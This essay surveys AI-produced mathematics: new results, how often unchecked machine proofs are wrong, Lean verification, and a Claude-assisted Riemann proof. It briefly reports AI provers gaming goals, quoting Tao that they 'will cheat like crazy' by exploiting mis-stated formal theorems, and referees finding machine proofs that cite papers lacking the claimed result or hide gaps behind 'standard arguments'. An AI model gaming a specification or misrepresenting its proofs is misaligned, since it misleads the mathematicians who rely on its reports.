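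The unit-distance proof fits this explanation well. Most people who worked on the problem were combinatorialists, who seldom study towers of number systems. Number theorists knew about the towers, but two of those who commented on the proof, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had never come across the problem. Coding theorists had used the same towers for decades. But reading can't be the whole explanation, because Tsimerman knew both the problem and the number theory. Wood believes that if somebody had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. They had no reason to look for one. For problem 1196, wide reading explains almost nothing, since everyone who had worked on it knew the identity that solved it.

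Machines can also make more attempts. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto observes that the best mathematics AI had done on its own by May came from working through entire lists of problems, whereas a person picks a few and stays with them. The successes should therefore be weighed against the number of attempts. A system with a one per cent chance of settling each of the 1,221 problems in the Erdős collection would be expected to settle about twelve, and hardly anyone would hear about the other 1,209 attempts. Wood similarly notes that the unit-distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

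The rank search relied most heavily on making many attempts, and it set records without a new idea. FunSearch, a DeepMind system that Moradifam describes, was a little more inventive. A language model wrote large numbers of short programs, an automatic test scored what each one constructed, and the best programs became the basis for the next round. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) than any known before.

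Repeated attempts can also help in finding ideas, provided that each one builds on the last. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the unit-distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the agents carried forward partial results and records of what had failed, and they produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure that OpenAI's model had found. That a publicly available general model could reach this idea through repeated attempts suggests that it was not found by luck. However, the people running the system already knew that the conjecture was false and had chosen the problem for that reason.

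Persistence also matters in another way. Tsimerman thinks that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. The spanning-tree result may be an example, but its authors say only that the ideas came from the model, not how it reached them, so it is hard to tell which of these explanations applies.

The remaining explanation is that a machine is free of a field's habits of thought, and problem 1196 is the best evidence for it. The specialists had all the knowledge they needed and plenty of time, but they customarily began with the same move, which ChatGPT didn't make.

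Habit also steered mathematicians away from trying to disprove the unit-distance conjecture. Erdős always said he believed it, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős collection, thinks people therefore spent most of their effort trying to prove it. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, said "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it". Shankar found that most of the model's written working, by contrast, went into building a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked out the right one methodically when it reached it.

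It is odd that a system trained on mathematicians' writing should escape their habits, but Gowers suggests a reason. A person who spends a year on an unlikely idea may lose the year, while a model can "try quite hard" on something that will probably fail and lose little time. If so, some of what looks like open-mindedness comes from how little time each attempt takes. The model also appears to have habits of its own. It built its towers from cubic steps, though quadratic ones would have been simpler, and the only objection to quadratic steps in its working is that they might cause "nuisances". It also relied on many primes, though Sawin later saw that one was enough.

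### Whether recombining known methods counts

Castelvecchi wrote in May 2026 that AI systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature. The unit-distance proof looks like a good example. Alon and colleagues trace its main ingredients to Golod and Shafarevich, to a 2007 argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and to work on towers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. But they consider it new to let the number systems grow without limit in a problem about points in a plane.

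Most human proofs would fail the same test. Litt mentions two celebrated examples, Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite-field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Dvir showed that a set containing a line in every direction must be large, and his argument relies mainly on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of low degree can't vanish at too many points. Huang's proof uses a nineteenth-century fact about how the eigenvalues of a matrix relate to those of a smaller matrix inside it. Both proofs are a few pages long and use tools that any graduate student might know. Mathematicians admired them because nobody had thought of using those tools on these problems.

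The charge is true of much of what machines have done, but it doesn't distinguish them from people. The difficulty of finding a given combination matters more, and Gowers and his research group at Cambridge have proposed a way to think about this. If an expert receives a series of hints, each as short as possible, until they can complete the proof without further help, the total length of the hints measures the proof's difficulty. The expert could do without the hints by trying every possible series, but the number of series doubles with each extra yes-or-no hint, so a proof made entirely of known parts may still be out of reach.

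For the unit-distance problem, Gowers thinks an expert would need a fairly short series of hints: that the conjecture is false, that Erdős's grid is worth generalising, and that one should take number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a closely related Erdős problem, on the number of distinct distances, would have needed a much longer series. When he first heard the news, he mistakenly believed that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample, which a machine might come upon by trying many things.

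He also bet that his relief would not last long, and that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could call easier than expected. Later results bear him out. Aaronson describes how, in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which for a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, looks almost the same, and for an n-by-n matrix the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that this is not true of the permanent. Proving this requires ruling out every possible way of doing the calculation, so finding a single example could not have settled it.

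Some machine proofs also contain parts that experts don't recognise. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked for many years on the Unique Games Conjecture, on the proof that OpenAI released in October. She said it "invents a completely new bizarre code" and suspected that a more natural proof might exist, using a code that people already knew.

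## How often unchecked proofs are wrong, and what checking adds

A mathematician reading an informal proof judges whether each step follows, mostly by trained recognition. A learned prover that writes in prose and accepts its own work relies on a similar kind of judgement. Without a proof checker, it isn't obvious which of them deserves more trust.

Even a very low error rate adds up over a long argument. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and its author has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 2,000 steps, it is about 86%. To bring the risk for 200 steps down to 1%, the author would need an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

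Real errors occur mostly in the hard steps, and a competent reader can repair many of them in a line or two. But a single error that nobody can repair leaves the theorem unproved.

### What mathematicians miss

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the end of a series of lectures in Cambridge. As Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts, a reviewer then found a serious flaw. The reviewer, Nick Katz of Princeton, spent that summer checking part of the manuscript line by line and sending Wiles questions. The proof depended on a bound on the size of a certain group, and Wiles could not answer Katz's question about it. He took another year to fix the proof, with help from Richard Taylor, by reviving a method he had abandoned.

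Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014) how an error in one of his papers went unnoticed for years. He had written the paper in 1992–93 and lectured on it in 1999–2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only during these lectures that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma did not hold as stated. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications.

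In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to another of Voevodsky's theorems, which he had published with Mikhail Kapranov about eight years earlier. Neither Simpson, Voevodsky nor Kapranov could identify the wrong step in the proof, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013 despite knowing about the counterexample. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be right. He spent much of the rest of his career working on proof checkers.

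The whole Italian school of algebraic geometry had the same trouble. In 1904 Federigo Enriques published a proof of a central theorem about surfaces. Poincaré proved the theorem by quite different methods in 1910, but in 1921 Francesco Severi pointed out a gap in Enriques's argument, and the two quarrelled for years over how to fill it. Severi also made mistakes. In 1921 he claimed that all plane curves of a given degree with a given number of simple crossings, and no other singularities, belong to one family. He was right about curves that are all in one piece, but his proof was wrong, and Joe Harris gave the first correct one in 1986. In the 1930s Severi built a theory on a claim about sets of points on surfaces, and David Mumford refuted the claim in 1968.

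In most of these cases the theorem was true and only the proof was faulty, so the experts' intuition was more reliable than their proofs. But Severi seems to have been as sure of his false claim as of his true one, and Voevodsky was sure of a false theorem for more than twenty years.

Mathematicians can also disagree about a proof short enough to read in a minute. For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians an argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. It goes roughly as follows.

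1. For any k other than −1, the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant.
2. Changing the constant turns this into (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) plus a constant.
3. As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x. At x = 2 and k = −0.99, for example, it is 0.696, and ln 2 is 0.693.
4. So the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant.

The conclusion is true, but the last step assumes that if functions approach a limit, their integrals approach the integral of that limit. This can fail. A spike of height n and width 1/n, starting at zero, always has area 1, yet as n grows, its height at any fixed positive point becomes zero and stays there. The assumption does hold for xᵏ, so the question is whether the argument needed to justify it.

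About a quarter of the mathematicians judged the proof valid and the rest invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after the researchers showed them the objection, so they were applying a different standard for what a proof may leave out, not overlooking the gap.

Nobody has measured how many published proofs contain a serious error. Maurice Lecat, a Belgian mathematician, published a book of mathematicians' mistakes in 1935, but lists like his include only errors that somebody noticed. Most papers have few readers who check them as closely as Deligne checked Voevodsky's. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Live Science that he suspects even some well-known and closely studied proofs have problems.

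### Machines on unpublished problems

Machine error rates are easier to measure because researchers can give a system problems and have experts grade its answers. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, collects problems whose solutions the contributors know but have not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ten such problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages.

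They tested four systems between 28 May and 1 June 2026. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs from academic teams that called publicly available models many times. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The contributors had already tried their problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and the models had solved none of the ten used in the test.

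The systems produced 39 solutions, because one system failed on one problem for technical reasons. About thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and every solution had at least two referees. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. Revisions were minor if the referee judged that a mathematician in the field could so obviously fix the error that nobody would need to review the correction. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

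Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. One answer, to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, impressed the referees and used a different approach from the contributors' own. Two more problems received answers that might work after substantial repair. No system made much progress on the last, a metric geometry question from Larry Guth of MIT. The best single system got six or seven problems basically right, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

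Counting passes does not distinguish a system that admits it has no answer from one that gives a wrong answer. A system that solved three of ten problems and declined the other seven could be more useful than one that solved four and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for the other six.

The project had no human competitors, so it does not show how often specialists would have failed in the same 24 hours. The contributors had taken from a few days to several months on their own proofs. Each proof also went to a referee before the test, and some needed revision.

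Referees repeatedly found that machine solutions gave great detail on the routine parts and little on the hardest step, sometimes with the remark that it followed from "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Several answers to one problem, on paper Möbius bands, followed an earlier paper by the problem's contributor almost line by line without citing it.

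Errors of this kind are hard to spot for readers whose instincts come from human proofs. Terence Tao told Live Science that a bad mathematician used to be a bad mathematical writer too, and that "AI has broken that signal". In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao adds that human authors leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Machine prose often lacks these traces, so the hard and easy steps look alike. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, readers have lost a cue their intuition depended on.

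### How wrong proofs can outnumber right ones

The share of convincing proofs that are right depends on how hard the problems are, as well as on the system. In an invented example, a system attempts 1,000 problems at each of three levels of difficulty. When it fails to find a correct proof, it produces a convincing wrong one 10% of the time, and otherwise gives up or writes something obviously bad.

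| Difficulty | Correct proofs | Problems without a correct proof | Convincing wrong proofs | Share of convincing proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 400 | 40 | 94% |
| Medium | 100 | 900 | 90 | 53% |
| Hard | 20 | 980 | 98 | 17% |

The system is equally careful at every level of difficulty, but it fails so much more often on hard problems that its wrong proofs there outnumber its right ones by about five to one. The same applies to people, as editors of mathematical journals have long known from the proofs of famous conjectures that people send them.

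Suppose a referee reads the convincing proofs, accepts every right one, and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones. For the hard problems, 20 right proofs and about 10 wrong ones pass, so 67% are right. A second referee who is just as good, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, leaves only about one wrong proof and raises the share to 95%. If the second referee misses exactly the same wrong proofs as the first, the share stays at 67%.

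The First Proof solutions provide a real example with numbers like those in the hard row. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for automatic graders built from the second batch. The researchers excluded everything from one system, whose proofs each contained many errors, along with some other solutions. Of the 16 proofs left, 13 were flawed and 3 were correct. A grader may face a mix like this, but because of the exclusions, it isn't the systems' failure rate.

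Developers often have a model check its own proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, trained for Olympiad problems. In the first round, the model writes 128 attempts at a proof, then checks each distinct proof 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks are usable and every usable check gives full marks.

Such repetition works well against errors that the model sometimes notices. If it has a 10% chance of catching a mistake on each reading, its chance of missing it in all 64 readings is 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850. If it never notices that kind of mistake, 64 readings are no better than one. The researchers therefore had a jury of three models from other companies (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) judge the final proofs. If the jurors' first scores were far apart, they marked the proof again after seeing one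 another's assessments, and the lowest mark counted. This should help, although the three companies train their models on much of the same text.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten second-batch problems, including Guth's. A model checked nine of the answers, and the tenth answer was partial. This total is therefore not directly comparable to the seven problems that passed human referees.

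### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model on 372 problems or groups of related problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. By the company's own count, reported in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

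About 156 of the 372 (42%) came with complete Lean proofs, and the other 200 or more relied on prose proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's notes as saying that the papers were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company found a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and, with it, a construction used in two others. OpenAI withdrew all three. By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's revision history also showed repairs to 14 other proofs, which they call normal for mathematics at the frontier.

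Of the 722 papers, three were withdrawn and 14 repaired, for a total of 17, or 2.4%. That is a minimum, because four days is very little time to read several hundred research papers. It also covers only the papers OpenAI chose to publish, and the model presumably wrote many more proofs. Journals don't provide a comparable figure for people, because they print corrections over years or decades. We therefore can't tell from the release whether the model's unchecked proofs are more or less reliable than a good specialist's.

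Papers that depend on one another are riskier than papers that stand alone. One of the most important results in the release, on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

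The same release contains a much better supported proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis, which was proved the following month. The paper is 199 pages long, but Lean has checked the proof, and somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's public library, so a number theorist can read it in minutes.

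Reading the prose is now the slow part. In late October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) used *oai-math-revised* to invite students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they found hard to understand and incompletely referenced. Tao describes the same backlog at the Erdős problems website, which has collected dozens of machine-written proofs. He thinks many are probably right, but a substantial number have no expert volunteer to check them, and some submitters say they are not qualified to do so.

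Earlier in the year, OpenAI had found it difficult to judge even ten proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's answers to the project's first batch of problems and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI at first thought the model's answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

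### What a proof checker settles

Lean changes what people have to read. In August OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. The technology company noze notes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that the release lists twelve formal statements and the axioms behind each. To check whether the results hold, a reader can examine those statements and the definitions they use instead of 249 pages of argument.

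Mathematicians had good reason to want formal checking before machines wrote proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pile of oranges. After about four years, twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project that finished a complete formal proof in 2014. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he feared that nobody else had gone through the details. Volunteers formalised the critical part in Lean within six months and found that the proof was right.

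Formalising a published proof sometimes reveals a mistake. Sébastien Gouëzel found one while formalising Vladimir Shchur's peer-reviewed proof of a theorem about spaces of negative curvature, and in 2019 the two of them published a corrected version with a new argument.

Even when a checker accepts a proof, the formal statement may differ from the theorem people have in mind, as the following one-line proof shows.

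```lean
theorem difference_nonneg (a b : Nat) : 0 ≤ a - b := Nat.zero_le _
```

A Lean theorem that a − b ≥ 0 for all a and b of type `Nat` looks to a mathematician like the claim that subtracting one whole number from another never gives a negative result. That is false, because 2 − 3 = −1. Lean accepts the theorem because `Nat` has no negative numbers, and 2 − 3 is defined there as 0. The proof is valid, but it concerns a different kind of subtraction. The same convention can make a true statement false. With ordinary subtraction, (a − b) + b always equals a, but in `Nat` it equals 3 when a = 2 and b = 3.

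An error of this sort is harder to see in a long definition. It is also more dangerous with a learned prover, which may exploit the mistake in a way that no person would look for. In Tao's experience, AI systems given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. According to Weatherall and Wolfson, the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who defends the Standard View, relies on people to judge whether a formal statement matches the original. On his account, a formal claim expresses a theorem if competent and sufficiently motivated mathematicians can come to agree that it does.

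Someone must also check what the proof assumes. Lean's `sorry` command lets users leave a step unproved, and users can also add their own axioms. Both are useful in unfinished work, and Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) explains how graders treated such cases in a contest that accepted proofs in several formats. They counted code that used `sorry` or an axiom to import a known theorem as only a partial solution, and a formal proof with extra assumptions as having major issues.

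The proof that Lean checked may differ from the published prose argument. For the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the formal proof takes a different route from the main paper. Such mismatches are more than an occasional problem, because one informal proof can correspond to many formal ones, sometimes in different systems, an observation Weatherall and Wolfson credit to Fenner Tanswell. There may therefore be no single formal proof that the prose abbreviates. A theorem can be certain while its published explanation contains a mistake, so mathematicians can safely use the theorem, but a lemma they take from the prose may be false.

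People worry less about faults in the checking program itself because Lean's core is small, other programs can repeat its checks, and experts have studied the axioms for decades.

### An expert, a machine, and a machine with a checker

The evidence allows a rough comparison of three ways to decide whether a proof is right.

| | Expert alone | Machine without a checker | Machine with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
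| Accuracy | Usually right about the theorem, but gaps in the proof can survive for years | High on easier problems; on hard ones, wrong proofs may outnumber right ones | Practically no invalid steps, but the formal statement may be wrong |
| Scale | Weeks or months for a long paper | Hundreds of papers at once, more than experts can read | Hundreds of papers, and people need to read only the statements and definitions |
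| Shared blind spots | Colleagues trust the same authors and the same familiar arguments | Copies of one model miss the same errors | None in the steps, but prover and checker both accept a mistranslated statement |

A machine that checks its own proofs can work at a larger scale and lower cost than people can. There is no good evidence that it is more accurate, and the second First Proof round suggests that in May 2026 it was less accurate than a careful specialist. The best systems have since proved much harder theorems, but that doesn't show how often their unchecked proofs are wrong. A model can reread a proof 64 times without getting bored, but because the same model does every reading, it may miss the same error each time.

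With a checker, machine reasoning is also more accurate than human practice. A sign error like the one behind OpenAI's three withdrawals would have stopped a Lean proof at that step. Lean's checks don't depend on reputation either, so an argument like Voevodsky's, which seminars accepted because it looked like others they trusted, would have passed only if every step was valid.

This guarantee comes mostly from the checker, and a person who formalises a proof gets it too. Machine reasoning adds speed. Jiang and colleagues stress how much expert effort the older formalisations took, and Hales's project lasted more than ten years. OpenAI attached complete Lean proofs to about 156 groups of results on one day, many of them in areas where a human team might never have found the time.

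An expert is still better placed to judge whether a formal statement captures what people meant to ask, because the meaning depends on how mathematicians use the words. Simple checks can make that judgement more reliable. Two people can translate the same theorem into Lean independently, and Lean can then check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. They can also test a definition on cases with known answers. For example, trying `difference_nonneg` with a = 2 and b = 3 would reveal a problem.

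## Choosing what to study and understanding why results hold

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanation in prose. Lean specialists confirmed within a day that it was correct, but nobody could yet say why the hypothesis was true.

Mathematicians used to gain some understanding when they found a proof, because they could hardly find one without it. If machines can now provide certainty without understanding, the case for human mathematicians depends more on understanding and on two abilities that seem to require it, inventing concepts and recognizing which problems deserve attention.

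### How the Riemann proof came about

Riemann's hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s above 1 and has a standard extension to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If it is true, the hypothesis implies that for x above 2,657, the number of primes up to x differs from Gauss's estimate, li(x), by less than √x ln x / (8π). At one million that allows a difference of about 550, and the actual difference is 130.

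Alpöge's proof descends from an argument for an older theorem about curves. The curve y² = x³ + x + 1 has nine points modulo 5, compared with the typical six, and the older theorem limits the difference to 2√5, or about 4.5. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such limits. He built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at the x-coordinate of every solution, just as (x − 1)² has a double zero at x = 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero m times at each of these x-coordinates, there are at most D/m of them.

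The trick has no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes, because it tests whether a zero is repeated by differentiating the polynomial, and whole numbers have no derivative. Alpöge describes the replacement in his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he found the real setting that resembled it. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To handle a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X theta lifts, each standing in for one repeat of a zero.

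Alpöge expected one of Claude's suggestions to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". By his account, he chose the direction and Claude had the idea he found most surprising.

Hardly anyone saw the result coming. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast generated by Claude that put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

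### Certainty first

Alpöge first said that his written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later he admitted that the number was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The draft has about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. In a separate check at the University of Waterloo, all 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann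 Hypothesis*). On the day of the release, Konstantin Kakaes had predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean among mathematicians, said of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the remark and lists what people did about it in the following days. Alpöge had written of a strong intuition that the proof would be massively simplified, "likely immediately", and he was right. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, shortened the proof by a factor of roughly 58, to about 300,000 lines. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument, and Jimmie Adriazola wrote a 73-page account that lists the steps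 it takes on trust. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of number systems, assuming three published theorems.

Rubinstein's 265-page guide, produced with Claude, Codex and Gemini, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions in classical language, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore learn how the parts fit together, but not yet why the main inequality holds. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

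A proof in readable prose was also available that week, but it was wrong. It was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's release, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers had used AI models to find problems in it. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

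### What a proof is for

A reader can know that a theorem holds without knowing why. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n², so 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof is by induction. The first case holds because 1 = 1², and each later case follows from the one before because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Every step is valid, but a reader may still find the result a coincidence.

Another proof starts with an n-by-n square of dots. Adding a border along two adjacent sides takes 2n + 1 dots and makes the next square, so the odd numbers are the sizes of the borders. The proof also suggests trying the same thing with cubes. Adding a layer to three faces that meet at a corner of an n-by-n-by-n cube takes 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks, so the running totals of 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on should be cubes, which they are.

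In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say they think mathematicians want both certainty and this kind of insight from a proof. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible notion, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. Proofs used to rarely meet one notion without the other, because nobody could write a very long valid proof without first grasping what made the theorem true. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, met only the logical notion, and De Toffoli and Duede regard it as an answer and not yet a solution. They apply the same standard to people. When William Thurston announced a great theorem about three-dimensional spaces with incomplete proofs, he provided insight without certainty, and critics complained that this blocked the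 way for others.

De Toffoli and Duede's case for intelligibility rests partly on trust. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof, unlike an expert's word, lets readers check a claim for themselves. Readers lose some of that ability when nobody can follow the proof. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check on Alpöge's files, as dozens of people did, but they still have to trust a program, whereas a reader of Euclid trusts only their own reasoning.

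De Toffoli and Duede are convincing about what the Lean files lacked on 20 November, but less so if they mean that the files were therefore not a proof. Sernau, Rubinstein and the others extracted their explanations from those same files, so by that definition Alpöge's code would become a proof once somebody wrote a good guide to it. It seems simpler to say that he had a proof but no explanation of it.

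Knowing that a result is true is also useful in itself, even to people who don't understand the proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number n is prime. It runs a short calculation with one small number after another, and a composite n fails at least one of these calculations. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, trying every number up to 2(ln n)² is enough, which for a 100-digit number means about 106,000 trials. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised hypothesis, so mathematicians have known since November that this version of the test never errs.

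### Tao's five stages

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) compares Alpöge's Riemann proof with two results on fluids that Alpöge and others had proved with heavy AI help. He ranks the three by how far mathematicians had digested them. A readable proof about the Euler equations comes first, followed by a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations whose strategy was clear but whose text needed rewriting. The Riemann proof comes last.

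The ranking follows from Tao's argument, in a 2026 lecture, about what mathematicians should aim for. If they aim only to solve as many problems as possible, they will get many wrong solutions. If they insist on checking, they may get correct proofs that nobody understands. If they also insist on clear writing, they may get more papers than anyone can absorb. So Tao adds further stages until the goal includes a place in the standard theory of the subject. He thinks this last stage, in which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", is the most valuable.

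| Stage | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Complete on 16 November |
| Checking it | Complete by 21 November |
| Explaining it | Under way, with guides that take central steps on trust |
| Acceptance by other mathematicians, who publish it and build on it | Mathematicians accept the theorem, and a few have begun to extend the method |
| A place in the textbooks | Years away, although a much shorter version exists |

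Tao quotes Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians have no quota of theorems to meet and should judge their work by whether it helps people "understand and think more clearly". From this Tao derives the rule that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a checker has accepted the proof. The rule would keep a lot of unreadable material out of journals. Applied strictly to what Alpöge posted, it would also have delayed the shorter version and the guides, which other people could write only because he had released the code.

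In September, Tao (2026) published a broader complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration he had signed with 24 other Fields medallists. They accept that AI can now solve major problems but hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which others would then study and simplify until they reached a textbook. The medallists fear that companies chasing solutions as a benchmark will solve such problems without producing those ideas. In his lecture, Tao cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

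In *This is normal bad work* (2026), the computer scientist Sophie Huiberts writes that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Journals send back papers by humans that fail to do this, and she holds OpenAI's October release to the same standard.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will age badly. In his reply, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never digested. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which satellites have made trivial.

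The comparison with sailors works for Miller's test for primes, because sailors only wanted to know where they were. It works less well for people who want to know what the primes are like. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. In discussing Navier–Stokes, it explains that it wants a proof because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty.

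Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames mathematicians too. Universities have long counted papers when they hire, he writes, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing what the profession rewarded. As a remedy, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems.

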